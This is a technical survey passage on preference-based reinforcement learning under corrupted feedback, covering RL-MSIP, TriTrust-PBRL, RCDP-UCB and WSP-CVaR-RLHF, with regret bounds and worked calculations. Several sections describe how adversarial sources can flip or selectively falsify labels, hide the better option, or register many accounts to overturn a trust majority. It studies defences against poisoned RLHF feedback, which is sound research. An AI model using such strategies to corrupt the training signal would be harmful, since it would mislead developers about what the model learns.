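Online systems often collect labels from several sources, such as annotators, experts and AI judges. Some labels arrive only after the learner has made further choices. In 2026, some researchers adapted uncertainty weights to handle multiple sources and late labels, and others tried to learn how much to trust each source.

### Learning from M labels per comparison

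In March 2026, Shi and colleagues presented RL-MSIP ("RL from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences"). In each episode, all M sources compare the learner's trajectory with one from the reference policy. Each source has an imperfection budget of ω.

Regret here is the loss in winning probability instead of reward. If the best policy would beat the reference 70% of the time and the learner's policy 65%, the episode adds 0.05 to the regret. This removes κ from the bounds, because a reward difference that barely changes the winning probability adds little regret. But the best policy in this sense may not have the highest average reward. A policy that always earns 1 more than the reference beats it 73% of the time. One that earns the same as the reference half the time and 2.4 more the other half averages 1.2 more but wins only 71% of the time (own calculation, using the logistic function).

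RL-MSIP repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the comparison function, which gives the probability that one trajectory beats another, by weighted least squares on all M labels. A confidence set contains every comparison function that stays close enough to this estimate on past pairs.
2. It estimates the transitions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another. Before seeing the next state, it fixes a function that gives every state a value, and it fits the transition model to predict that value. The model therefore has to be accurate only where accuracy matters for planning.
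3. It picks the policy with the highest optimistic chance of beating the reference. This is the estimated chance plus bonuses for uncertainty about the comparison function and the transitions.
4. It thins out its records. It keeps each comparison with a probability that rises with its importance, the largest share it could contribute to the difference between two candidate functions. A comparison kept with probability 20% counts five times, so the totals remain correct on average.

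The weights in the first step generalise those of RCDB to rewards without known features. Each weight is min(1, χ/u), where u is the largest disagreement about the new comparison within the confidence set, relative to the disagreement on earlier comparisons (derived here from the paper's formulas). All M labels of a comparison get the same weight, so RL-MSIP does not identify which source is unreliable.

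False labels influence which policies the learner runs, and so which transitions it collects, even though they don't falsify the transitions themselves. For this reason, RL-MSIP also weights the transition data by uncertainty.

The fourth step keeps the bonuses simple enough to analyse, but it adds an error of HTε to the general bound, where H is the number of steps per episode and ε is an accuracy setting. With T = 10,000 and H = 1, keeping this error at 20 requires ε = 0.002. At that setting, the rule always keeps a comparison of average importance (own calculation, ignoring logarithms). The step therefore either adds noticeable regret or removes little data.

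### The gain from more sources

When the transitions are known and the reward is linear, the regret of RL-MSIP is of order d√(T/M) + dω. Language models fit this case because the next state is the text so far plus the new token. The table shows the bound for T = 10,000 with d and all constants set to one (own calculations).

| Sources M | Clean term √(T/M) | ω that doubles the bound | Average deviation per episode at that ω | Bound at ω = 20 | Bound at ω = 100 |
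|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 percentage point | 120 | 200 |
| 25 | 20 | 20 | 0.2 points | 40 | 120 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 points | 30 | 110 |

With 25 sources, the clean term falls from 100 to 20, and so does the amount of imperfection the learner can tolerate without a worse rate. More sources never raise the bound, but they help less as ω grows. At ω = 100, increasing the number of sources from one to 25 lowers the bound from 200 to 120, and no number of sources brings it below 100.

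The 25 sources supply 250,000 labels in total. A single source could supply the same number over 250,000 episodes, with a loss bound of 500 when labels are honest. The average loss per episode would be the same, 0.002, but the system would run inferior policies for 25 times as many episodes (own calculation).

If the learner must also estimate the transitions, the bound gains a term of order √(H²p³T), where p is the number of features in the transition model. More sources don't reduce this term, because all M labels concern the same pair of trajectories and the learner still sees each transition only once. With five steps per episode and three transition features, the term is about 2,600 (own calculation), far more than the 80 units that 24 extra sources remove. The paper's abstract gives the bound as √(T/M) + ω without mentioning this term.

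The designer must supply ω or an upper bound on it, which works like the tolerance threshold C̄. Shi and colleagues suggest √(T/M) as a default, which is 20 in the example with 25 sources.

### The matching lower bound

No algorithm can have regret of lower order than the larger of √(T/M) and ω. The √(T/M) term comes from a problem in which all labels are honest and one option is better than the rest by a margin too small to detect with MT labels.

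For the second part, Shi and colleagues use two options, one with a winning probability ω/T higher than the other's. Every source answers by tossing a coin. A source deviates from the ideal by ω/T only when the learner picks the better option, so it stays within its budget over T episodes. The labels contain no information about which option is better, so the learner picks the worse one half the time and loses ω/2 on average. With ω = 20 and T = 10,000, the learner cannot detect the advantage of 0.2 percentage points during the run and loses 10 on average.

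The upper and lower bounds match in T, M and ω but not in d, because the upper bound contains dω and the lower bound only ω. The argument behind RCDB's lower bound closes the gap between these two terms. Suppose one of d options beats the reference 75% of the time and the others 50%. The sources can hide the better option by choosing each answer with 50% probability the first 4ω times the learner picks it, which makes the total loss of order dω (own calculation). This argument requires sources that can change their behaviour during the run, which the model allows.

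### Shared bias

Averaging labels from several sources reduces only the errors that differ between sources. If an ideal judge would prefer answer A 60% of the time, a single label varies around this figure with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, and the average of 25 independent labels has a standard deviation of about 10 points. But if all 25 sources share a bias toward short answers that lowers A's winning rate to 55%, the average of their 10,000 labels over 400 comparisons will typically be within about half a point of 55% (own calculations). More labels would only bring the average closer to 55%. AI judges built on the same model could easily share such a bias.

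Shi and colleagues prove that the average label has 1/M of the variance of a single label but may have the same total deviation ω. Their bound covers the worst case, in which all sources err in the same direction.

They also show that the regret of a learner that pools all labels and allows only for random errors can be as high as ω√T, or T if that is smaller. With T = 10,000 and ω = 20, this is 2,000, compared with 40 for RL-MSIP with 25 sources. The proof takes the rate from earlier work on corrupted bandits, but a simple example confirms that pooling labels in this way is dangerous.

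Suppose two options actually beat the reference 75% and 50% of the time, but all 25 sources at first prefer the better one to the reference only 25% of the time. After six tries, the learner has 150 labels for the better option. Its optimistic estimate, which allows about 25 percentage points for chance, falls just below 50%. The learner then stops trying that option and loses 1/4 in nearly every remaining episode, or about 2,500 in all. Each source has deviated by a total of only 3. With a single source, the same effect would take about 148 tries and a total deviation of 74. Pooling therefore makes an unprotected learner easier to mislead, because the learner becomes confident after fewer tries (own calculations).

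The bound for RL-MSIP is too loose when only a few sources are bad. For example, 24 sources might be honest while one always reverses its opinion, reporting a 60% preference as 40%. Over 10,000 episodes, the bad source's deviation adds up to 2,000, and the bound is 2,020 because ω has to cover the worst source. But the average label's deviation adds up to only 80, and the proof uses nothing else about the sources, so the bound could be 100 (own calculation).

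### Trust that can turn negative

A source that always reverses its opinion is as informative as an honest one, provided the learner knows that it does so. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, try to learn this from the labels. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, gives each expert k a trust value α_k and models the probability that the expert prefers trajectory i to trajectory j as

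σ(α_k · (r_i − r_j)),

where r_i and r_j are the estimated rewards. A positive α_k means that the learner believes the expert, a value near zero means that it ignores the expert, and a negative value means that it reads each label the other way round.

The method jointly trains the experts' trust values and a neural network that estimates the rewards. An expert's trust rises when their labels agree with the current reward estimate and falls when they contradict it. The method rescales the trust values so that the largest has size one, and further reduces the influence of experts whose trust is close to zero.

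The labels alone aren't enough to identify the honest experts. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted labels unchanged, but a policy trained on the reversed rewards would be optimized for the worst outcomes. TriTrust-PBRL resolves this ambiguity by starting with equal trust in every expert and a reward estimate of zero for every trajectory. The first update then works like a majority vote, and later updates reinforce its result.

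Hosseini and colleagues tested this on simulated preferences with four experts, who each labelled 256 separate pairs. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction over 200 runs.

| Experts | Reward estimate starts at zero | Large random starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 hostile | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 hostile | 0% | 62.5% |

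With three reliable experts and one hostile one, the average trust value was 0.84 for the reliable experts and −0.84 for the hostile one. A larger test covered all 66 possible mixtures of ten experts, each of them reliable, random or hostile. Starting from zero, the method succeeded in about 99% of runs when reliable experts outnumbered hostile ones, but did little better than chance when the two groups were equal in size.

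They then added the method to PEBBLE, an algorithm that alternates between learning a reward from comparisons and improving a policy. In one simulated task, a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. With one hostile expert out of four, TriTrust-PBRL reached a success rate of about 85%, while ordinary PEBBLE stayed near zero. RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons, reached roughly half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate. An algorithm trained on the true rewards reached 100%. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the best competing method 570. These tests used ten runs each and somewhat favour TriTrust-PBRL, because the competing methods do not use the experts' identities and were not designed for an expert who is always hostile.

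A hostile expert can be more useful than a random one. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, training with two reliable and three random experts gave a score of 263. Replacing one of the random experts with a hostile one raised the score to 533. Such a replacement helped in three of the four cases Hosseini and colleagues could compare, with five runs for each mixture.

RL-MSIP can't exploit a hostile source in this way, but unlike TriTrust-PBRL, it has a regret guarantee. Hosseini and colleagues prove only that the labels determine the rewards and trust values, up to the common sign and a constant added to all rewards. Their proof requires different experts to label some of the same pairs, but in the experiments they all labelled separate ones. TriTrust-PBRL also depends on a reliable majority, which an adversary could overturn by registering enough accounts.

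Learned trust also doesn't protect against an adversary who lies selectively. When a simulated expert reversed its answers only 25% or 50% of the time, the method gave it near-zero or slightly positive trust, which reduced its influence but didn't reverse its labels. An expert who falsifies 100 of 10,000 labels would agree with the others on almost everything and keep nearly full trust (own inference). Uncertainty weights limit the damage from those 100 labels however good the source's record is.

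### Late labels

RCDB assumes each label arrives before the next choice. In Oh's model, a label may arrive many rounds late, and an adversary can flip up to C labels. The delays are either random, with an average of μ rounds, or chosen by an adversary whose delays add up to at most Λ rounds.

Oh's algorithm, RCDP-UCB, works without information about which kind of delay is present. It can also handle features that become visible only after the choice, such as the temperature of a delivered meal, by training a model to predict them. If the predictions improve fast enough, this adds a regret term that grows like √T. The discussion below leaves these features out.

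The algorithm uses RCDB's rule for weights, min(1, χ/‖φ‖), with a lower clipping threshold:

χ = √d/(C + D), where D = max(√Λ, μ).

The same rule works for both problems because false and missing labels affect the estimate in similar ways. A false label puts a wrong entry into the equation for the estimate, and a late label leaves its entry out until it arrives. As in RCDB, no entry can be longer than χ. The proof allows an error of χ for each flipped label and 3χ for each missing one, so the total error is at most χ(C + 3D), up to constants and logarithms. With the threshold above, this is of order √d, like the allowance for randomness in honest labels.

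D reflects how many labels can be missing at once. For n labels to be missing together, the most recent needs a delay of at least two rounds, the one before it at least three, and so on, so the delays total more than n²/2. An adversary with Λ = 10,000 can therefore withhold at most 141 labels at any moment. With random delays, the number of missing labels is of order μ, up to logarithmic factors.

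Late labels do far less harm than false ones because they eventually arrive. If every label in a run of a million rounds arrives exactly 100 rounds late, only about 100 labels are missing at any time, so the delay adds about as much to the bound as 100 flipped labels would (own calculation).

This also applies to training in batches, where the learner requests many labels before updating. With batches of 1,000 labels, the delays over a million rounds add up to about 500 million, so √Λ is about 22,400. But at most 1,000 labels are missing at once, and the proof requires only this maximum. A designer could therefore use D = 1,000, which is √T, and the bound would only double (own calculation).

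### Why corruption and delay add

The regret of RCDP-UCB is of order

d(√T + C + D).

Oh explains that the usual analysis leads to a term of order C·D. That analysis measures uncertainty from the labels that have arrived, so a longer delay raises the uncertainty and, with it, the possible influence of every false label.

RCDP-UCB avoids this by calculating uncertainty from all chosen pairs, including those whose labels haven't arrived, and fixing each pair's weight as soon as the pair is chosen. It fits the estimate only to the labels that have arrived. Later delays can't change a weight, so a flipped label never has more influence than χ, however many other labels are missing. Each missing label adds its own limited error, so the errors from flipped and missing labels add rather than multiply. With C = 25 and D = 100, the sum is 125, while the product would be 2,500.

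The sizes of C and D must still be known or assumed, because χ depends on them. The stated bound also omits κ, which appears in the lower bound.

### The remaining gap and the experiments

Oh's lower bound for delay comes from an opening phase in which no labels arrive and the learner has to guess. For delays chosen by an adversary, the delay term is √(dΛ) in the lower bound and d√Λ in the upper bound. With d = 10 and Λ = 10,000, these are about 316 and 1,000, which differ by a factor of √d. For random delays, the delay term is dμ in both bounds.

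In both constructions the possible loss per round grows with d, which weakens the match. With features of length at most 1 and a fixed radius B, as in RCDB's guarantee, the learner can lose at most 4B per round. An opening phase of D rounds then adds a loss of order B·D, with no factor of d (own calculation). Whether delay must cause d times that loss remains open.

In the main experiments, Oh simulated 2,000 rounds with ten options and ten known features. The adversary could flip 25 labels, and D was 100 for both kinds of delay. Averaged over ten runs, RCDP-UCB had lower regret than RCDB and the three unweighted algorithms from RCDB's experiments. It also did best when all the algorithms learned to predict the hidden features.

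Oh attributes the advantage over RCDB to the new weights, but the two algorithms also choose pairs differently, and the experiments don't separate the effects of the two changes. RCDB looks for the best pair as a whole, while RCDP-UCB first takes the option with the highest estimated reward and then finds its strongest challenger, with a bonus for uncertainty. The weights also can't have worked quite as intended in such a short run. With the threshold from the theorem, a learner that kept comparing the same two clearly different options would need more than 3,000 comparisons before new labels received full weight (own calculation). Nearly all labels therefore had reduced weight throughout, whether or not the learner was still uncertain about the pair.

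## One label per episode and protection of the worst outcomes, 2026

Most of the guarantees so far concern average reward, so a learner with low regret can still occasionally fail badly. In September 2026, Ni and Lai presented an algorithm that protects against the worst outcomes instead. WSP-CVaR-RLHF ("weighted streamed-preference CVaR RLHF") applies RCDB's uncertainty weights to multi-step trajectories. It uses one label per episode and has a regret guarantee against a strong adversary with a total flip budget C.

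Earlier research had solved parts of this problem. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) first studied learning over several steps when an adversary can corrupt both rewards and transitions. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, then achieved regret in which the corruption term is added rather than multiplied. Both papers use numerical rewards. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (2023) and Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, learn risk-averse policies from comparisons but assume honest labels. R-P2R tolerates flipped labels about trajectories but needs a cap for each trajectory and many answers to the same question.

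### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at tail level q is the average return over the worst fraction q of episodes. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, or a safe route, which always returns 0.6. Which route has the higher CVaR depends on q (own calculation).

| Tail level q | CVaR of the fast route | CVaR of the safe route |
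|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.6 |

At q = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average and the fast route is better. Below q = 0.5, the safe route is better.

An equivalent definition is more useful for planning:

CVaR = max over b of [b − (average shortfall below b)/q].

The shortfall is how far the return falls below the threshold b, or zero if it doesn't. For the fast route at q = 0.2, the best threshold is b = 1. The return falls 2 below this threshold in one run out of ten, so the average shortfall is 0.2 and the CVaR is 1 − 0.2/0.2 = 0.

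Ni and Lai apply CVaR once, to the total return of an episode. The iterated version in the 2023 paper applies it again at every step to the remaining return, which is more conservative.

### Fixing the weight before the label

Each episode proceeds in a fixed order:

1. The learner calculates a reward estimate and a confidence set from past labels, chooses a policy and runs it.
2. It subtracts the features of the fixed reference trajectory from those of the new one and calculates its uncertainty about the difference. The weight is then min(1, χ/uncertainty), as in RCDB.
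3. A person compares the new trajectory with the reference.
4. The adversary sees the true label and decides whether to flip it.
5. The learner records the resulting label with the weight from step 2.

In RCDB, the learner chooses the pair, so it can calculate the weight in advance. Here it chooses only a policy, and the trajectory depends partly on chance, so it can calculate the weight only after the episode ends, and must do so before the label exists.

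Suppose a trajectory beats the reference 60% of the time and the learner halves the weight of every loss because losses look suspicious. Wins then make up 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75% of the total weight, even if every label is honest (own calculation). More labels would not correct this bias. If the weight is fixed in advance, the random errors of honest labels average to zero, and the proof can account for flips separately.

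The proof also requires the environment's randomness in each episode to be independent of anything only the adversary knows, such as which earlier labels it flipped. Flips can affect future trajectories only by changing the labels the learner sees and, through them, the policies it chooses.

Ni and Lai make two changes to RCDB's estimation step. They keep the estimate within the allowed set of parameters, so the link function always has a slope of at least κ where the proof requires it. They also give every comparison full weight if the designer supplies C = 0, which turns off the defence.

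### Planning with the return still needed

Planning with CVaR has to take past rewards into account, while ordinary planning can ignore them because they are the same whatever the learner does next. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and one step remains. A cautious action gives 0.2 for certain, while a gamble gives 0.5 with probability 60% and nothing otherwise. If the learner has already earned 0.4, it needs another 0.1, so the cautious action has no shortfall and the gamble has an average shortfall of 0.04. If it has earned only 0.1, it needs another 0.4. The cautious action then falls short by 0.2 and the gamble by 0.16 on average, so the gamble is better (own calculation).

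Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that it is enough to add one number to the state, the return still needed to reach the threshold. After each step, the learner subtracts the reward it has just earned from this number. It can then plan backwards from the end of the episode, choosing the action with the smallest expected shortfall for each combination of state and return still needed. It then compares the possible starting thresholds using the formula above. In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023), Wang, Kallus and Sun used this method to build a learning algorithm for numerical rewards.

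WSP-CVaR-RLHF never observes a reward, so it subtracts its model's predicted reward. Following the principle of optimism, it jointly chooses a policy, a threshold, and a reward parameter from the confidence set to maximize the predicted CVaR.

Because every trajectory is compared with the same reference, subtracting the reference's reward shifts all returns, and so every policy's CVaR, by the same amount. This leaves the regret unchanged. If the reference varied from episode to episode, a bad result could mean only that the reference happened to have a high reward.

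### Why the two terms depend differently on q

Regret is now the gap in CVaR between the best policy and the policy the learner ran, added up over T episodes. For known transitions and a constant B, Ni and Lai prove that with high probability it is at most of order

(d/κ)√(T/q) + dC/(κq),

plus terms that don't grow with T, except through logarithms, and are no larger than the second one when C is at least 1.

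A simple case explains both powers of q. Suppose the robot meets ice in a share q of episodes, and its choices matter only then. The CVaR at level q is its average return on ice. About qT labels concern icy episodes, and an adversary can use all C flips on them. The learner's loss in those episodes is then on the order of d√(qT) + dC, leaving out κ, as in RCDB's guarantee. But in every episode, with or without ice, CVaR regret counts the loss the policy would have on ice, so the total is 1/q times as large, or d√(T/q) + dC/q. The lower bounds for duels also apply to the icy episodes, so in general no algorithm can avoid either power of q (own derivation; Ni and Lai prove only upper bounds).

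Their proof covers cases where the bad episodes are harder to separate. They write CVaR as a weighted average in which each trajectory has a tail weight g. This weight is 1/q for the worst trajectories and zero for the good ones, and it averages to one. The tail weights appear only in the proof and are unrelated to the uncertainty weights.

Let W_t be the largest disagreement within the confidence set about the reward of trajectory t. The regret in an episode is at most the average of g·W over the trajectories that the policy could produce. For comparisons with full uncertainty weight, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

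∑ g_t W_t ≤ √(∑ g_t) × √(∑ g_t W_t²) ≤ √T × √((1/q) ∑ W_t²),

ignoring small fluctuations. The first factor uses the fact that tail weights average one, and the second uses their upper limit of 1/q. As in RCDB's proof, ∑ W_t² is at most of order d²/κ², so the result is (d/κ)√(T/q). Using the upper limit in both factors would have given the weaker bound d√T/(κq).

For comparisons with reduced weight, the disagreements W_t sum to at most order dC/κ. All of them could fall on trajectories with tail weight 1/q, which gives a bound of order dC/(κq).

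The clean term is therefore about 3.2 times as large at q = 0.1 as at q = 1, and the corruption term is ten times as large. The table shows both terms for d = 10, a million episodes and 1,000 flips. It uses B = 1, for which κ is about 0.197 in Ni and Lai's scaling, and omits constants and logarithms (own calculations).

| Tail level q | Clean term | Corruption term | Sum | Flips that double the clean bound |
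|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,000 | 51,000 | 102,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 161,000 | 509,000 | 670,000 | 316 |
| 0.01 | 509,000 | 5.1 million | 5.6 million | 100 |

No learner can lose more than 2BT, which is 2 million here, so the bound is uninformative at q = 0.01. The last column is √(qT). Before the bound doubles, a designer protecting the worst 1% of episodes can therefore tolerate only a tenth as many flips as one who cares about the average.

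### What the bound adds at q = 1

At q = 1, every tail weight is one and the bound becomes (d√T + dC)/κ. Di and colleagues proved the same rate for RCDB, but this bound covers decisions over several steps.

For this extension, WSP-CVaR-RLHF uses the features of the trajectory that the person actually saw. Treating each policy as a single option, with the average features of its trajectories, would not fit the labels. Suppose a policy beats the reference by 3 in a quarter of episodes and falls short by 1 in the rest. The average difference is zero, so a model based on average features predicts that the policy wins half its comparisons, but under the logistic function it wins only 44% (own calculation).

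With known transitions, the bound contains neither the number of states nor the number of steps. The adversary can also flip at most one label per episode, however long the episode is. But this favourable rate assumes that a trajectory's total reward stays within a fixed range. If the range grows with the number of steps, κ shrinks and the bound worsens quickly, as with R-P2R.

Ni and Lai's regret, unlike RCDB's, leaves out the second option, which here is the reference. This is reasonable if the reference is a recording that people rewatch, because the system doesn't have to run it again.

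### Learning the transitions as well

If the transitions are unknown, the learner estimates them from the states it has visited and keeps a confidence set for them too. It then plans with the most favourable combination of rewards and transitions. For S states, A actions and H steps per episode, this adds a regret term of order

(H/q)(SA + S√(AT)).

The adversary can't falsify the transitions, so this term does not depend on C, but it can still be the largest part of the bound. With ten states, five actions, five steps, a million episodes and q = 0.1, it is about 1.1 million, compared with 161,000 for the clean reward term in the table (own calculation).

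The factor 1/q arises because CVaR is sensitive to the probability of rare events. Ni and Lai give the example of a return that is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. If p is at most q, the CVaR is 1 − p/q, so at q = 0.1 an error of one percentage point in p changes the CVaR by 0.1.

But learners can usually estimate the probability of a rare event more precisely than that of a common one. After n observations, the typical error in a small probability p is about √(p/n). Since p is at most q, dividing this error by q gives at most 1/√(qn), which grows with the square root of 1/q rather than with 1/q itself (own calculation). Ni and Lai's confidence sets allow for the same error whether an event is rare or common.

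For numerical rewards with a known distribution, Chen (2026) proves in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* that Wang, Kallus and Sun's algorithm achieves the better rate. Its regret has a leading term of √(SAT/q), which matches their lower bound up to logarithms. Wang, Kallus and Sun had proved this rate only for returns spread smoothly over their range. Chen argues that at the threshold the algorithm selects, the average shortfall is at most q plus an estimation error. The variance of a number between 0 and 1 can't exceed its average, so the shortfall's variance is also at most about q.

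In the example above, Chen's bound is about 126,000, roughly a ninth of Ni and Lai's transition term. Most of the 126,000 comes from lower-order terms that still contain 1/q (own calculation, ignoring constants and logarithms). It is still unknown whether the same improvement is possible when the learner must also infer the rewards from corrupted labels.

### Experiments

Ni and Lai tested the algorithm in a small simulation with two-dimensional rewards and two-step episodes. The learner picks one of nine controllers, and one of four final outcomes then follows by chance. Some controllers are decoys that look best only to a learner that is too optimistic about the rewards or the transitions. Each run lasted 6,000 episodes with q = 0.2, and Ni and Lai adapted the four kinds of false feedback from RCDB's experiments.

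The main competing method, Global-UW, gives every comparison full weight and widens its confidence radius by C/√λ, where λ is the same as in RCDB's matrix. The table shows the range of average regret across the four kinds of false feedback, with C = 20 and ten runs each.

| Transitions | WSP-CVaR-RLHF | Global-UW |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 2,603 to 2,700 | 5,367 to 5,505 |
| Unknown | 3,559 to 3,630 | 5,943 to 6,026 |

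With known transitions, WSP-CVaR-RLHF had about half the regret of Global-UW and did better in all ten runs under every kind of false feedback. Having to learn the transitions added between 890 and 977 to its regret.

However, Global-UW is a weak baseline because its margin is proportional to C, while an unweighted learner needs a margin of only √(C/κ). With B = 1, λ = 1 and a 1% chance of failure, the radius in this experiment would be about 20 for WSP-CVaR-RLHF, 32 for Global-UW and 22 for an unweighted learner with the smaller margin (own calculation). The results therefore show that avoiding a needlessly wide radius helps, but they don't show that the weights are necessary.

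A third learner assumed that all labels were honest. Ni and Lai varied C while the adversary reversed only labels that favoured the truly better trajectory. At C = 0, all three learners had identical regret. With false labels, the unprotected learner could have lower regret than the protected ones in a run this short, because its smaller confidence set led it to explore less.

However, the unprotected learner's confidence sets were unreliable. With known transitions, its set contained the true reward parameter throughout in eight of ten runs at C = 60 and in none at C = 80. With unknown transitions, its sets contained the true values throughout in eight runs at C = 40 and in none at C = 60 or above. Both protected learners kept the true values in their sets in every run. This reliability matters to a designer who wants a guarantee against attacks that were not simulated.

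As with RCDB, the proof gives little information about a run of this size. For B = 1, the clean term, including constants and logarithms, is about 160,000, while no learner could lose more than 12,000 (own calculation).

### Conditions and computing cost

The reward of a trajectory must be the sum of rewards for its steps, each linear in known features. With enough features, the model can represent any fixed reward for each combination of step, state and action. Ten states, five actions and five steps require 250 features (d = 250). But the model can't represent a person who judges two collisions to be no worse than one, unless the state records that a collision has already happened.

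The designer must also supply a valid upper limit on C. Allowing for corruption as a precaution loosens the guarantee more than it does for RCDB. At q = 0.1 and a million episodes, allowing for √T = 1,000 flips makes the guaranteed bound about 4.2 times as large as it is without corruption, while at q = 1 it only doubles (own calculation).

The fixed reference can slow learning if it is much worse than the trajectories the learner is trying to distinguish. Suppose two trajectories are better than the reference by 3.0 and 3.2. They beat it 95.3% and 96.1% of the time, and separating these rates by two standard deviations takes about 9,700 labels. If people compared the two trajectories directly, the better one would win 55% of the time, and about 400 labels would be enough (own calculation). RCDB-S benefits from such comparisons between good trajectories, which a learner that always uses a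 weak reference never gets.

Planning is the main computational obstacle. The guarantee requires finding the exact optimum over all reward parameters in the confidence set, all thresholds and all policies, and also over all plausible transitions if the transitions are unknown. Ni and Lai prove that an optimum exists but don't give an efficient general method for finding it. In their experiments, the planner could try every policy.

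Even with known rewards, the return still needed can take any value in a range. Wang, Kallus and Sun make planning feasible by rounding rewards to a grid with spacing 1/√T. Planning then takes on the order of S²AHT² operations over the run, or about 2.5 × 10^15 for ten states, five actions, five steps and a million episodes. The rounding can also increase regret by as much as H√T/q, or 50,000 at q = 0.1. WSP-CVaR-RLHF would have to search over reward parameters as well. With ten values for each of ten coordinates, it would have to search ten billion candidates again in every episode (own calculations).
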